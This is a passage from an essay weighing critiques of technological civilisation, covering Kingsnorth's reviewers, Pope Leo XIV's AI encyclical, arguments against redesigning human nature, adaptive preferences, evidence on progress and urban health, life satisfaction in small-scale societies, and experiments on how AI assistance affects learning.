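The City Journal reviewer makes this kind of objection forcefully, calling the book "an aesthetic pitch for poverty". The reviewer asks which luxuries and which medical advances people should give up. These are fair questions, even though one would expect City Journal to defend industry, since its publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a free-market think tank. The reviewer says that Kingsnorth admits capitalism has raised living standards, yet offers no data for his prediction that prosperity is nearly over.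 The reviewer also finds his picture of peasants rosy, given that rural life involved much hardship and few treats.

Kingsnorth has a partial answer, because a family that gives up its television does not make anyone else poor. But his retreat depends on the rest of society carrying on without him. He has a laptop and an internet connection, and his book reaches readers through the industrial system he condemns. If the Machine is as dangerous as he says, a few thousand households leaving it would not slow it down, just as one conscientious company cannot save the lake in the ten-company model. These households would be more useful if Hanson's diagnosis is right, because they would try customs that almost nobody else is trying.

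The New Atlantis is friendlier, but its criticism is more damaging. Carman objects that Kingsnorth's idea of the Machine is too broad. Kingsnorth finds the Machine in ancient Egypt, the serpent in the Garden of Eden, Augustine, Thomas Aquinas, capitalism and liberal culture. If ambition and the desire for control are signs of the Machine, almost everyone is part of it, and the claim becomes too vague to be right or wrong. Kingsnorth also advises people to be reasonable without being rational, but does not explain the difference. Carman contrasts him with Iain McGilchrist, whom Kingsnorth admires. McGilchrist also thinks that the West relies too heavily on analysis, but he insists that civilisation would be impossible without it.

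Even so, Carman does not dismiss the book. He compares Kingsnorth to a woman in an Agatha Christie story who suspects that someone is slowly poisoning her. Hercule Poirot finds her account a little artificial, takes the train to Cornwall a day late and arrives to find her dead. Someone who waits for certainty about a slow harm may wait too long, but that reasoning would justify acting on any vague alarm unless the disruption caused by acting also counts. A day trip to Cornwall or a week without a phone causes little disruption, while dismantling an industrial economy that feeds billions of people would cause a great deal and would need much better evidence.

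### Leo XIV on AI and the technocratic paradigm

Pope Leo XIV shares much of Kingsnorth's unease but not his wish to withdraw. His first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about "safeguarding the human person" in an age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

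In recent papal teaching, the technocratic paradigm is the habit of judging everything by efficiency and control. Pope Francis used the phrase in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. In the passages collected in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that digital technology and AI are strengthening this habit. He thinks people can misuse particular tools, but that it is a graver risk that they will come to accept an "anti-human vision" as normal, by which he means a false idea of what makes a life full. For example, a care home resident might come to think that a good old age means a high independence score.

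This is close to Heidegger's fear, but Leo pays more attention to who holds power. He argues that making AI follow human morality is not enough if a few people decide what that morality is. Suppose one company's assistant ran the morning routine in every care home in a country. It might do exactly what its designers intended, and so succeed as an alignment project. But their idea of a dignified old age would be the only one available, and the residents and their families would have had no say in it.

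Leo also calls for people to "disarm" AI. He describes companies and countries racing for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to gain commercial or geopolitical dominance. Disarming AI would mean rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern, but not giving up the technology. Universitas quotes the aim as "preventing it from dominating humanity".

That is his clearest difference from Kingsnorth, who suspects that AI is a malevolent presence coming to life and wants people to keep as far from the Machine as they can. Leo can welcome a machine that helps the care worker lift a heavy resident, provided it serves them both. It is also harder to accuse Leo of ignoring the poor, because the tradition he invokes began with factory workers' pay and conditions, and its proposals did not include a return to the land.

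An encyclical cannot stop AI companies from racing each other, however. Like Alexander's clothing manufacturers, each could gain by carrying on after the others had stopped. Changing people's minds about who has the right to govern may be a first step towards rules that bind all the companies, but somebody would still have to write and enforce those rules. Leo's objection to a few people deciding the morality of AI is also awkward, because he leads a Church in which a few people settle moral doctrine. He can reply that nobody has to be a Catholic, whereas a patient may have no choice about the software that a hospital uses. That reply works only as long as the Church is seeking to persuade, and it leaves open what governments should do when their citizens disagree.

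### What survives without religious premises

Heidegger's argument does not rest on scripture, although he speaks of a "saving power" and ends by calling questioning "the piety of thought". Ellul was a Christian who also wrote theology, but according to EBSCO's reference article on him, he set his theological and sociological inquiries face to face and did not try to merge them. His claims about method and efficiency should therefore be judged on the evidence, whatever one thinks of his faith. Kingsnorth's argument is harder to separate from his faith. A reader who does not believe in spirits can accept what he says about neighbours and places, but not his suggestion that something malevolent is looking back through the screen.

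The objection to treating people as material is easy to defend. Immanuel Kant argued from reason that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" is important because people use one another all the time without wronging anyone. The tailor used his customers to earn a living, and they used him to get suits. A home would wrong him if it considered his wishes only as a way to raise a score. A manager can avoid this and still keep a timetable.

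Leo's argument about power does not depend on belief in God either. Anyone who thinks people should have a say in the rules they live under has reason to worry if a handful of companies choose the morals of a machine that everyone uses. This may be the most useful part of the encyclical for people who do not share his religion, because they could correct the problem he describes by law.

Nature is a harder case than people. For a Christian, a river is part of a creation that people did not make and do not wholly own. A critic without that belief can say that people love the river, that they need it, or that it has worth of its own. The first two reasons are easy to accept, but they allow a dam wherever people would rather have the electricity. The third would protect the river even then, but many people do not accept it. Heidegger describes seeing a river as more than a resource, but he does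 not show that people who see only a resource are mistaken.

Of the religious arguments, the case for accepting human limits keeps the least force for a secular critic. Leo discusses these limits together with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome them with technology. In Christian teaching, weakness and mortality are part of being a creature that depends on God and on other people, so someone who regards every limit as a defect has misunderstood what a human being is. A secular critic can agree that dependence often brings people closer, but would have to judge each limit by its effect on the people who live with it. If a drug cured the stiffness in the tailor's fingers, he could do up his own buttons in a minute, and the case against treating him as material gives him no reason to refuse the drug.

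## Whether human nature should be protected from redesign

A drug that cured a retired tailor's stiff fingers would restore an ability he had lost. His care home might prefer a drug that left his fingers stiff but made him happy to have someone else do up his buttons, because the morning round would run on time and he would have no complaints. No such drug exists, but several writers fear that genetic engineering, medicine or conditioning from birth could change people in this way on a much larger scale.

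Human nature means the traits typical of, or essential to, human beings. Philosophers dispute which traits these are and whether they matter morally. Unlike Leo XIV's case against transhumanism, the four best-known arguments for protecting human nature do not depend on belief in God, though a famous Christian made one of them.

### Lewis on the power of one generation over the rest

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, argued against redesigning human nature in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He used the Chinese word "Tao" for a shared morality he found in Confucian, Hindu, Jewish, Christian and other traditions.

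1. What people call humanity's power over nature is some people's power over others. Anyone with the money can travel by air, but the owners of the aeroplanes can refuse to carry them, and an enemy can use aeroplanes to bomb them.
2. Power over heredity and upbringing is power over everyone born later. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, they would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines.
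3. The people doing this would regard moral beliefs as natural products that they could manufacture. They could not appeal to duty or goodness to decide which beliefs to produce, because duty and goodness would be among the things they were choosing.
4. They would have only their own impulses to guide them, and those come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather.
5. The conquest of human nature would therefore put nearly everybody at the mercy of a few people's impulses.

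Lewis accepts that parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but he says that they used to teach a morality they were also bound by, and that their plans rarely worked. John Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry, and Lewis is grateful that real mothers and children were too stubborn to go along with such ideas.

Lewis's claim that the designers would have no standard left is the weakest part of his argument. A doctor who prevents an inherited disease acts out of compassion without having to treat compassion itself as open to redesign. Lewis leaves room for this, since he lets people reform a morality from within, as a poet may change a language he loves. Knowing where a value came from also does not force anyone to give it up. Parents who learn that evolution explains their love for their children go on loving them, and can use that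 love to judge other traits, such as a quick temper. Designers would have no standard left only if they put every value up for revision at once.

The point about generations is harder to answer. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) responds to a similar warning from the philosopher Hans Jonas about the "future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom argues that our descendants will presumably have better technology than we do, so if they would rather be less intelligent or die younger, they will be able to arrange it. This is a good reply about memory or lifespan, but it does not work for desires, because people whose ancestors had designed them to be content with their rulers might never want to reverse the change, even if they knew how.

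### Jonas on keeping human life possible

Jonas called for a new rule of conduct in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). As Jonas worded it in *Technology and Responsibility* (1980), people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

According to Jonas, earlier moral thinkers assumed that the human condition was fixed, so they never had to ask whether an action might alter it. Technology can now alter it, and the people affected may not yet be born. If those alive today have a duty to keep genuine human life possible, they must avoid anything that could end it.

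Jonas does not think that logic can establish a duty to ensure that humanity continues. Checking whether a rule is consistent cannot show whether humanity ought to continue, and he says that the ultimate basis for this duty "can only be metaphysical". Someone who does not share his metaphysics can therefore reject the duty without contradiction, although most people care enough about their grandchildren to accept some version of it.

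A more practical problem with Jonas's rule is that "genuine human life" is ambiguous. If it means a life in which people think, love and make choices, then descendants who lived to 200 could have one, and Bostrom could accept the rule. If it means a life with the traits people have today, Jonas needs a reason for preserving those traits. On either reading, the rule is most useful against changes that nobody could undo. It gives people little reason to refuse a pill they could stop taking.

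### Habermas on being the author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more worried about parents than governments. Under what its supporters call liberal eugenics, the state would stay neutral and let parents choose genetic improvements for their children. Habermas argues against this in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), whose main essay is *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*.

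1. People can see themselves as the sole authors of their lives only if no other person decided what they would be like.
2. Children can later dispute their upbringing, because their parents acted on reasons that the children can question and reject. Nobody can argue with a gene.
3. A designed person can never change places with the designer, whereas free and equal citizens must in principle be able to change places.
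4. A doctor may assume that a future person would agree to be spared a terrible disease, but parents may not assume agreement to traits that merely suit their own tastes.
5. A liberal society should therefore permit genetic treatment to prevent serious harm and refuse genetic enhancement.

Suppose musical parents choose genes that give their daughter perfect pitch. Habermas accepts that if she takes to the violin and makes the ambition her own, it hardly matters whether it came from genes or lessons. If she would rather repair engines, she can quarrel with her parents about the lessons and move on, but she cannot remove the gene, which still reflects what they wanted. He also asks whether people might get used to this and say "so what?" He answers that some children will reject the plan, and nobody can know in advance which ones.

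He thinks a democratic vote could not repair the inequality, even though the designed children would eventually become voters too. A law requiring everyone to pursue the same genetic goals would invade private life, and a law that merely allowed enhancement would leave each set of parents responsible for their choice.

Bostrom answers that the daughter has as much choice about her life as she would have had if her genes had been left to chance. She may even have more, since good health and a wide range of talents give her more options than they take away. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. This addresses the fear that designed children would be miserable, but it does not quite answer Habermas's point about equality, which does not depend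 on whether the children are happy.

Still, perfect pitch seems to give the parents no power over a grown woman who never touches a violin. The effects of upbringing are also harder to revise than Habermas suggests. He thinks psychoanalysis can resolve even neuroses, but no adult can choose a different first language, and some never recover from early neglect.

Later philosophers have disagreed about how much of the argument is sound. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, discusses Habermas together with Lewis. He thinks their objections fail and tries to explain why they appeal to so many people. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) is more favourable and treats the argument from autonomy as promising. *Genetic enhancement as care or as domination?* (2005) considers the question in terms of education, where adults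 have to guide a dependent child towards independence, and draws on both sides of the debate to ask parents to moderate their expectations.

That request seems to address the problem better than a ban on genetic enhancement does. A father who plans his son's career from birth can do harm with tutors alone. A mother can give her son a stronger immune system, which Habermas accepts, without planning anything for him. Genetic changes would pose a special danger if parents used them to make a child docile, because the child might then never raise the objections that Habermas wants every child to be able to raise.

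### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) argues in *Our Posthuman Future* that equal political rights rest on "the empirical fact of natural human equality". Biotechnology could remove that foundation by creating groups of people so different that they were no longer equal by nature. Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama asks what will happen to rights once people can be bred for these roles.

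In a Christianity Today interview about his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama warns that genetic engineering could undo what Black Americans and women won in their long struggle for full rights. He wants governments to regulate biotechnology, through international agreements if necessary. In a talk about the book, he says that regulation should steer biotechnology towards therapy and away from "human redesign". He does not accept that technology is unstoppable, since governments already forbid scientists to experiment on people without their consent.

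In a 1986 article, the philosopher of biology David Hull questioned whether humans share a nature. A species is a lineage that varies and changes, so there need not be any trait that all human beings have and nothing else has. Even if such a trait exists today, evolution could remove it. Hull also asked why people must be essentially the same to have rights.

Machery, in *Plea for human nature*, defends a more modest idea of human nature that is compatible with evolution. In his view, it consists of traits that people tend to have because of how the species evolved, such as walking on two legs. This is a reasonable answer to Hull, but it does not help Fukuyama much. A woman who has never been able to walk has the same rights as anyone else, so a trait is not a basis for rights just because it belongs to human nature in Machery's sense.

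A trait is not good just because it is natural. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that human nature contains bad things as well as good ones, so anyone who wants to protect some part of it has to explain what is valuable about that part. Sympathy is natural, but so is caring less about strangers. Bostrom makes the same point, and his longer list of bad things includes cancer, dementia, and our readiness to commit murder and genocide. There is still reason to be cautious about changing human nature, because traits that look separate may depend on each other. A treatment that removed aggression, for example, might also remove the nerve to stand up to a bully.

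In a separate reply about equality, Bostrom sees no reason why Western societies could not extend full moral status to posthumans, by which he means descendants with much greater abilities than ours. These societies have already extended it to women, to men without property and to people who are not white. The tallest 90% of the population could, in principle, get together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't, and laws and institutions already protect people whose strength and intelligence vary widely.

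Bostrom is right that rights do not require equal ability. People with severe intellectual disabilities have rights, and few would say those rights are weaker. Fukuyama's argument works better as a prediction about how the strong will behave. Unlike tall people, an engineered upper class might share schools, family wealth and a belief in its own superiority. Its members would also help write and enforce the laws that Bostrom relies on, and they might need very little from everyone else.

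### What education and medicine already do

Bostrom points out that a hunter-gatherer might think modern people were already posthuman. We read, fly, live among millions of strangers and survive infections that used to kill children. Schooling changes what people can think about, and vaccination gives them immunity they would otherwise have to get by falling ill.

Almost nobody wants to reverse these changes, so a general objection to altering people cannot be right. Fukuyama and Habermas reply by drawing the line between healing and enhancement. Vaccination is hard to classify this way because it improves a healthy body to prevent disease, although both men could count it as medicine. But the distinction does not clearly separate the tailor's two drugs, because his care home could describe his wish to dress himself as agitation and its drug as a treatment. That drug seems wrong because it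 removes his objection and leaves the cause in place.

### When people like what they have become

If misalignment is a gap between what people value and what they get, there are two ways to close it. Suppose the tailor wants ten things from his day and gets six. The home could supply the other four, or it could give him a drug that stops him wanting them. A survey of residents would show perfect satisfaction in both cases, and the drug might well cost less, but it would leave him with only six of the ten things he originally wanted.

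Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* describes a society whose Controllers breed people in separate castes, condition them to like the lives they will lead, and give them a drug for any remaining unhappiness. As Fukuyama describes it, nobody is lonely or ill, and a government ministry keeps the time between a desire and its satisfaction as short as possible. He quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass, who calls the citizens "happy slaves with a slavish happiness".

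Fukuyama fairly acknowledges that a critic can ask why anyone should go on feeling lonely or depressed just because their ancestors did, since our present emotions are a by-product of evolution. He answers by appealing to human nature as a source of values, which is open to Buchanan's objection.

Bostrom objects to the society in Huxley's Brave New World without appealing to human nature. He says its citizens are not posthuman, because the Controllers have stunted their minds and feelings and trained them not to want independence. Most of them are less capable than we are. So even a leading defender of enhancement does not think contentment is enough to justify a redesign. But his argument assumes that intelligence and independence are good even for people who do not want them, and the citizens would reject that. The assumption is easy to accept for an Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste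 whose makers deliberately damaged his brain, but it would be harder to accept if the Controllers had left everyone's intelligence intact and removed only the taste for solitude.

The political philosopher Jon Elster studied a milder version of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he dislikes them only because he cannot have them, so his dislike is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which forms without the person noticing, and contrasts it with the deliberate efforts to want less that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. If the tailor thought about his age and taught himself to accept help gracefully, he would not be like the fox.

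Elster also applies this to judging the Industrial Revolution. Industry may have given people more while their wants grew even faster, leaving them more frustrated than before. Counting satisfied wants would then favour life in the old villages. But if the villagers were content only because they had never had a chance of anything else, their contentment is weak evidence that they were better off.

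One sign of an adaptive preference, according to Elster, is that it reverses when the options return. If someone lowers the branch and the fox eats the grapes, he never really disliked them. Preferences that come from learning usually last. Someone who has grown to love opera still loves it after moving to a town without an opera house. This test can help identify ordinary resignation, but it would fail for redesign. If the home gave the drugged tailor his ten minutes back, he would still hold out his arms to be dressed, so the test could not distinguish the drug's effect from that of education.

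### Three tests of a change

One could ask whether people would approve of a change to human nature before it happens, whether they approve of it afterwards, or whether they could approve of how it came about, and the answers often differ. The last answer depends on whether they knew about the change, could refuse it, and can still change their minds.

| Change | Approval before | Approval after | Approval of the process |
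|---|---|---|---|
| A shy woman takes a drug to become outgoing, then misses her old self | Yes | No | Yes |
| A boy hates learning to read and is glad of it at thirty | No | Yes | Yes, if his teachers were open with him and he can now criticise them |
| The home hides the contentment drug in the tailor's tea | No | Yes | No |
| The home offers him the drug openly, and his only alternative is to be dressed in a rush | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
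| Huxley's Controllers design a citizen before birth | Nobody to ask | Yes | No |

Approval given after the change is the least trustworthy of the three, because whoever controls the change may also control whether people approve of it. It is also the easiest to collect, since a company or government only has to survey people once the change is complete.

Requiring people to approve changes to their values beforehand would protect them from being altered by a drug against their will, but it could also prevent them from being changed by reading. It lets people reject any later values that conflict with their present ones. A slave owner in 1780 might have refused any treatment or argument that would turn him into an abolitionist, and this test would have justified his refusal. People who do not exist yet cannot give approval, so Habermas has to guess what they would accept.

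Asking about the process gives better answers in both the tea case and the boy's. But the person's own opinion is not enough, because a well-made drug could leave the tailor perfectly happy that the home had deceived him. Somebody also has to check what he knew, whether he was free to say no, whether he could stop, and whether the person who made the decision gained from his contentment.

The open offer is the most difficult case in the table. The home explains the drug honestly, and the tailor takes it because he cannot bear another morning of a hurried stranger pulling at his shirt. He approves before and after, and he can stop whenever he likes. But he wanted ten unhurried minutes. His consent shows that he prefers the drug to being rushed, but it doesn't settle whether the home should have made him choose between them. If the owners could afford the extra staff, they have used the drug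 to avoid paying for them. If they could not, the drug is more like a painkiller, and it would be cruel to withhold it. Telling these cases apart requires a view of what a care home owes its residents, which none of the three tests supplies.

Edelman and colleagues distinguish reflective change from manipulation by asking both whether people approve of a change and how it came about. This test works only while the change leaves people's ability to reflect intact, so it gives little protection against the influence on preferences that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes.

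A society whose members have come to like it has achieved alignment only if they could have come to dislike it. That condition is demanding, but it does not require anyone to decide which human traits are sacred. It allows literacy, vaccination and probably perfect pitch, and it rules out engineered docility even if everyone is pleased with the result. It also applies to unplanned changes. Many people still complain about how much they use their phones. If a survey in 2070 found no such complaints, the phones might have improved, or people might have forgotten what they used to do instead. Researchers could find out by paying some of them to live without phones for a year and then asking again. The Controllers in Huxley's *Brave New World*, who exiled people to islands when they began to think for themselves, could not have risked such an experiment.

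## The view that technological civilisation serves people well, and the evidence

Defenders of technological civilisation compare it with what came before, while critics tend to compare it with something better, such as a village where people know their neighbours. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that reason, science and concern for human welfare have made most people's lives much better over the past two and a half centuries. His standard for progress is deliberately modest. Almost everyone would rather be alive than dead, healthy than sick and fed than hungry, so he counts it as progress when more people are alive, healthy and fed.

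| | Early nineteenth century | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | About 43% | 3.7% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 30 years | 73 years (2024) |
| Adults who can read | About 12% | About 87% |
| People in extreme poverty | About three-quarters | About 10% (2025) |

The older figures are rough estimates by historians, collected by the website Our World in Data. The recent ones come from United Nations agencies and the World Bank. About 132 million children are born each year. At the death rate of 1800, about 57 million of them would die before their fifth birthday. In 2023, about 4.8 million children died before that age.

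The fall in child deaths makes a much stronger case for technology than any benefit of social media. Parents want their children to live and would still want it after any amount of reflection, and both they and their children are better off for it. Max Roser, founder of Our World in Data, adds that the world is still awful, is much better than it was, and could be much better again. His position is harder to attack than plain optimism because, on his view, the remaining 4.8 million child deaths are a reason for more medicine.

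The poverty figures are the most disputed. In *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue that estimates based on national income miss the food and shelter that people once got without paying for them. They also argue that colonial rule and the early spread of capitalism made many people poorer, and that most of the improvement came in the twentieth century, with help from political movements. They may well be right about who deserves credit for the improvement, since clean water in a city requires both engineers and voters who make the council pay for pipes. Their objection weakens the figures on child survival much less, because those depend on counting deaths rather than estimating the value of food that people grew for themselves.

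Past gains don't guarantee future ones. Writers on gradual disempowerment can accept nearly all of this record, because they think institutions looked after people while those institutions needed healthy, educated workers.

### What migration shows

Defenders also point to what people do when they can choose. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow observed in 1959 that wherever the poor had the chance, they left the land for the factories as fast as the factories would take them. Simpson's *Into the Woods*, a University of Zurich article, reports that about 4.5 billion people now live in urban areas and that the figure may reach 6.5 billion by 2050. Some of that growth comes from births in the cities, but a great many people have moved there and few have gone back.

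People also moved to cities when death rates were much higher there than in the countryside. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because a fast-growing town has more small children, whose deaths lower the average, but Manchester really was much less healthy. The move shows that workers preferred the city if they thought the wages were worth the risk, but it is much weaker evidence if they had no land to go back to or did not know how great the risk was.

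Migration can also work like the TikTok trap. A young woman might leave her village after the school has closed and most of her friends have gone. She prefers the city to the village as it is now, but she might have preferred the village as it used to be to both. People who have tried both ways of life would be better judges. Benjamin Franklin complained in 1753 that colonists whom Native Americans had captured young often escaped back to the woods after being ransomed. He also wrote that Native American children brought up by colonists went back to their relatives, so perhaps people mostly prefer what they know or the people they love. Colonial Pennsylvania also lacked antibiotics and other modern medicine, which might lead people to choose differently today.

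Migration is good evidence that most people prefer modern life to the alternatives they have, though those alternatives are partly the result of other people's migration.

### Bodies in a new habitat

Longman and Shaw's review, which appeared in *Biological Reviews* in November 2025, challenges the defenders on health, where their case is strongest. Loughborough University's *Human biology is ill-adapted to modern cities*, a press release on the review, lists four kinds of harm that it attributes to crowded, polluted and industrial surroundings:

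- infertility and falling sperm counts;
- allergies and autoimmune disease;
- slower mental development and faster mental decline;
- reduced strength and endurance.

Much of the case for these long-term harms consists of trends and comparisons between groups. Fertility has fallen and chronic inflammatory diseases have become more common as countries have industrialised. Shaw told Simpson that sperm counts have dropped dramatically since the 1950s, and links this to pesticides, herbicides and microplastics. But much else has changed since then, including how much people weigh, and a trend cannot show which change is responsible. Falling birth rates are even weaker evidence, because contraception lets healthy couples have one child or none.

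The broadest claim, as Simpson reports it, is that industrialisation has severely compromised both survival and reproduction. The claim about survival is wrong if it means that fewer people survive. The claim about reproduction can be checked roughly. For most of history the world's population hardly grew, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who reached adulthood. Women now have 2.3 children on average, and about 95% of children reach adulthood, which gives about 2.2. By this measure, people are doing about as well as their ancestors did, and they did far better during the twentieth century, when the population nearly quadrupled. The claim fits countries with very low birth rates, such as South Korea, much better than it fits the world as a whole.

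Longer lives also explain part of the rise in chronic disease, since people who survive childhood infections can live long enough to develop heart disease. But this does not rule out the narrower claim that something about industrial surroundings makes people ill. Allergies often begin in childhood, so an ageing population cannot explain their rise. Medicine may be saving more people than dirty air and noise are harming. In that case Pinker and Shaw could both be right, and the sensible response would be to keep modern medicine while reducing air pollution.

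Experiments can separate the effect of a place from differences in who lives there. *Outpaced by Industry* (Longman, Todorova and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis this way, and describes its test as the first for physical performance. The researchers recruited 36 healthy adults, who spent 90 minutes in an ancient woodland and 90 minutes in Loughborough town centre, on separate visits in random order. After each visit they pedalled an exercise bike against increasing resistance until they gave up. The main analysis covers the 25 people, 19 of them women, who reported working hard enough to be near exhaustion. They lasted 14.6 minutes on average after the woodland visit and 13.5 after the town visit. The difference of 1.1 minutes has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.9, and Longman and colleagues class the effect as small.

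The participants' oxygen use and most other heart and lung measurements were about the same on both days. But they felt less exhausted when they stopped after the town visit, so the researchers think mood is at least part of the explanation. On the study's scale of bad mood, scores fell from 98 to 86 in the woods and rose from 94 to 99 in the town, though the rise was small enough to be chance. This looks more like a benefit from the woods than harm from the town. A third visit, to somewhere like a quiet living room, would have helped to distinguish the two.

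The participants also knew where they had been, and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The woodland was only loosely like the world of early humans, since the researchers drove people there and gave them a chair, a mat and a snack bar, and they faced no predators. Longman and colleagues suggest that industrial surroundings may be undermining evolutionary fitness, but one minute on an exercise bike is weak evidence for that. They would need to show that the effect builds up in people who live in towns, and that it changes how long they live or how many children they have.

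Shaw's group also ran a larger experiment in which 160 people spent three hours in one of two Swiss forests or in a busy part of Zurich. Simpson reports that the people in the forests had lower blood pressure and a better immune response, while those in the city showed strong stress reactions. In the Loughborough experiment, blood pressure changed by about the same amount in both places. The Swiss visits were longer, which may explain the difference, but conflicting results on such a basic measure do not yet support Shaw's statement, in Loughborough University's press release, that contact with nature is "a biological necessity".

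A more sweeping theory holds that mismatch is the normal result of using technology. *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare* argues that inventions stimulate some evolved traits too much and others too little, and that people then invent remedies which cause new problems, in a never-ending cycle. Ellul makes the same point when he compares such remedies to digging a new hole to fill an old one. But some of these cycles end. Smallpox spread easily because people had crowded together in towns, and vaccination wiped it out by 1980.

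Shaw grants that industry has brought many people tremendous wealth, comfort and healthcare. He wants healthier cities and more time in nature, and Pinker would have no reason to object to either.

### High satisfaction on a low income

Surveys of life satisfaction also seem to favour the defenders, at least when they compare poor countries with rich ones. In the 2022 *World Happiness Report*, which uses data from the Gallup World Poll, no country with an income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5 out of 10, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. It is less clear how much extra income helps a country that is already fairly rich. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* (Proto and Rustichini, 2013) allowed for lasting differences between countries and found that satisfaction rose with income up to about $15,000 per person and then flattened.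 Within a country, satisfaction often stops rising as the economy grows, which economists call the Easterlin paradox.

These surveys mostly cover people who live in industrial societies or on their poor edges. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) instead draws on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 rural sites in 18 countries, where most people live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. The average life satisfaction score was 6.8 out of 10, although most sites had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Four sites averaged more than 8, as high as the happiest rich countries or higher.

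Part of the contrast with the Gallup figures comes from the wording. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life, which may make them think of money. Galbraith and colleagues asked how satisfied people were, which usually produces higher scores. In the latest round of the World Values Survey, which also asks about satisfaction, the average was a point higher than Gallup's for the same countries, and countries' scores had no significant relationship with income. Subtracting a point from the small-scale societies' score gives 5.8, which is still above every country in Gallup's lowest income group, but not by much. The gap between the two questions also tends to be larger where people are poor.

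The average also hides large differences between places, which show up when one groups the 19 sites by region.

| Region | Sites | Lowest and highest site | Average of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 6 | 6.3 to 8.6 | 7.9 |
| Asia, Algeria and Fiji | 7 | 5.3 to 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6 | 5.1 to 5.8 | 5.4 |

All 19 communities depend heavily on nature, so living close to the land does not by itself make people satisfied. Wealth does not explain the pattern well either. Mongolians in China's Ordos Desert owned far more than most of the others and averaged 5.3, while riverside communities in the Brazilian Amazon averaged 8.4 with less than a tenth of the possessions. Richer households tended to be slightly more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5% of the differences between individuals. A model that also included people's villages explained 35%. Something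 about the villages matters, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support and trust. Hunger, illness, past oppression and local habits of answering such questions may matter as well.

*Happy just because* (2021), by contrast, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, and many people could not say in detail why they were satisfied. It warns that such surveys risk imposing Western ideas of happiness on people who do not share them.

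The sites had some contact with industry. Researchers estimated wealth partly by counting possessions such as motorbikes, televisions and mobile phones, and 64% of the households had received some cash during the study. The researchers chose the sites for research on climate change and interviewed heads of households. A survey like this cannot show what life was like before modern medicine, and it cannot include anyone who died young.

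Length of life matters when comparing whole ways of life. Suppose people in a village rate their satisfaction at 8 and live for 50 years on average, while people in a city rate theirs at 7 and live for 80. The village has higher current satisfaction, but multiplying satisfaction by years gives 400 for the village and 560 for the city. Multiplying is crude, because nobody knows whether a life at 8 is worth twice a life at 4, but it is less crude than ignoring how long people live.

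The study therefore refutes the idea that people need high incomes to be satisfied, and it gives critics a good reason to ask what the extra consumption is for, particularly given the damage it does to nature. The study does not show that industrial society makes people less satisfied. People in several of the richest countries are very satisfied and live long lives.

### What AI does to learning

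Most people have used AI for only a few years, so long-run averages are of little use and the evidence comes mainly from experiments. In autumn 2023, researchers gave some pupils at a large Turkish high school access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version with instructions meant to protect learning, and the rest worked without AI.

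Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48% and a tutoring version raised them by 127%. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The tutoring version removed most of this harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they were learning, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

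Practice grades rose while learning fell, a clear case of a proxy failing to track what it was meant to measure. But the study covered one school, a few hours of teaching and a model that developers have long since replaced.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults with a newer model, GPT-5. In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group got 57% right and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

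The first experiment had a flaw, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with an AI assistant could pass that test easily. They dropped 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. Their second experiment, with 667 people, excluded people based on a short test given beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. There is fairly good evidence that a quarter of an hour with an AI assistant can leave people slightly worse at the task, and weaker evidence from these two experiments that it makes them give up.

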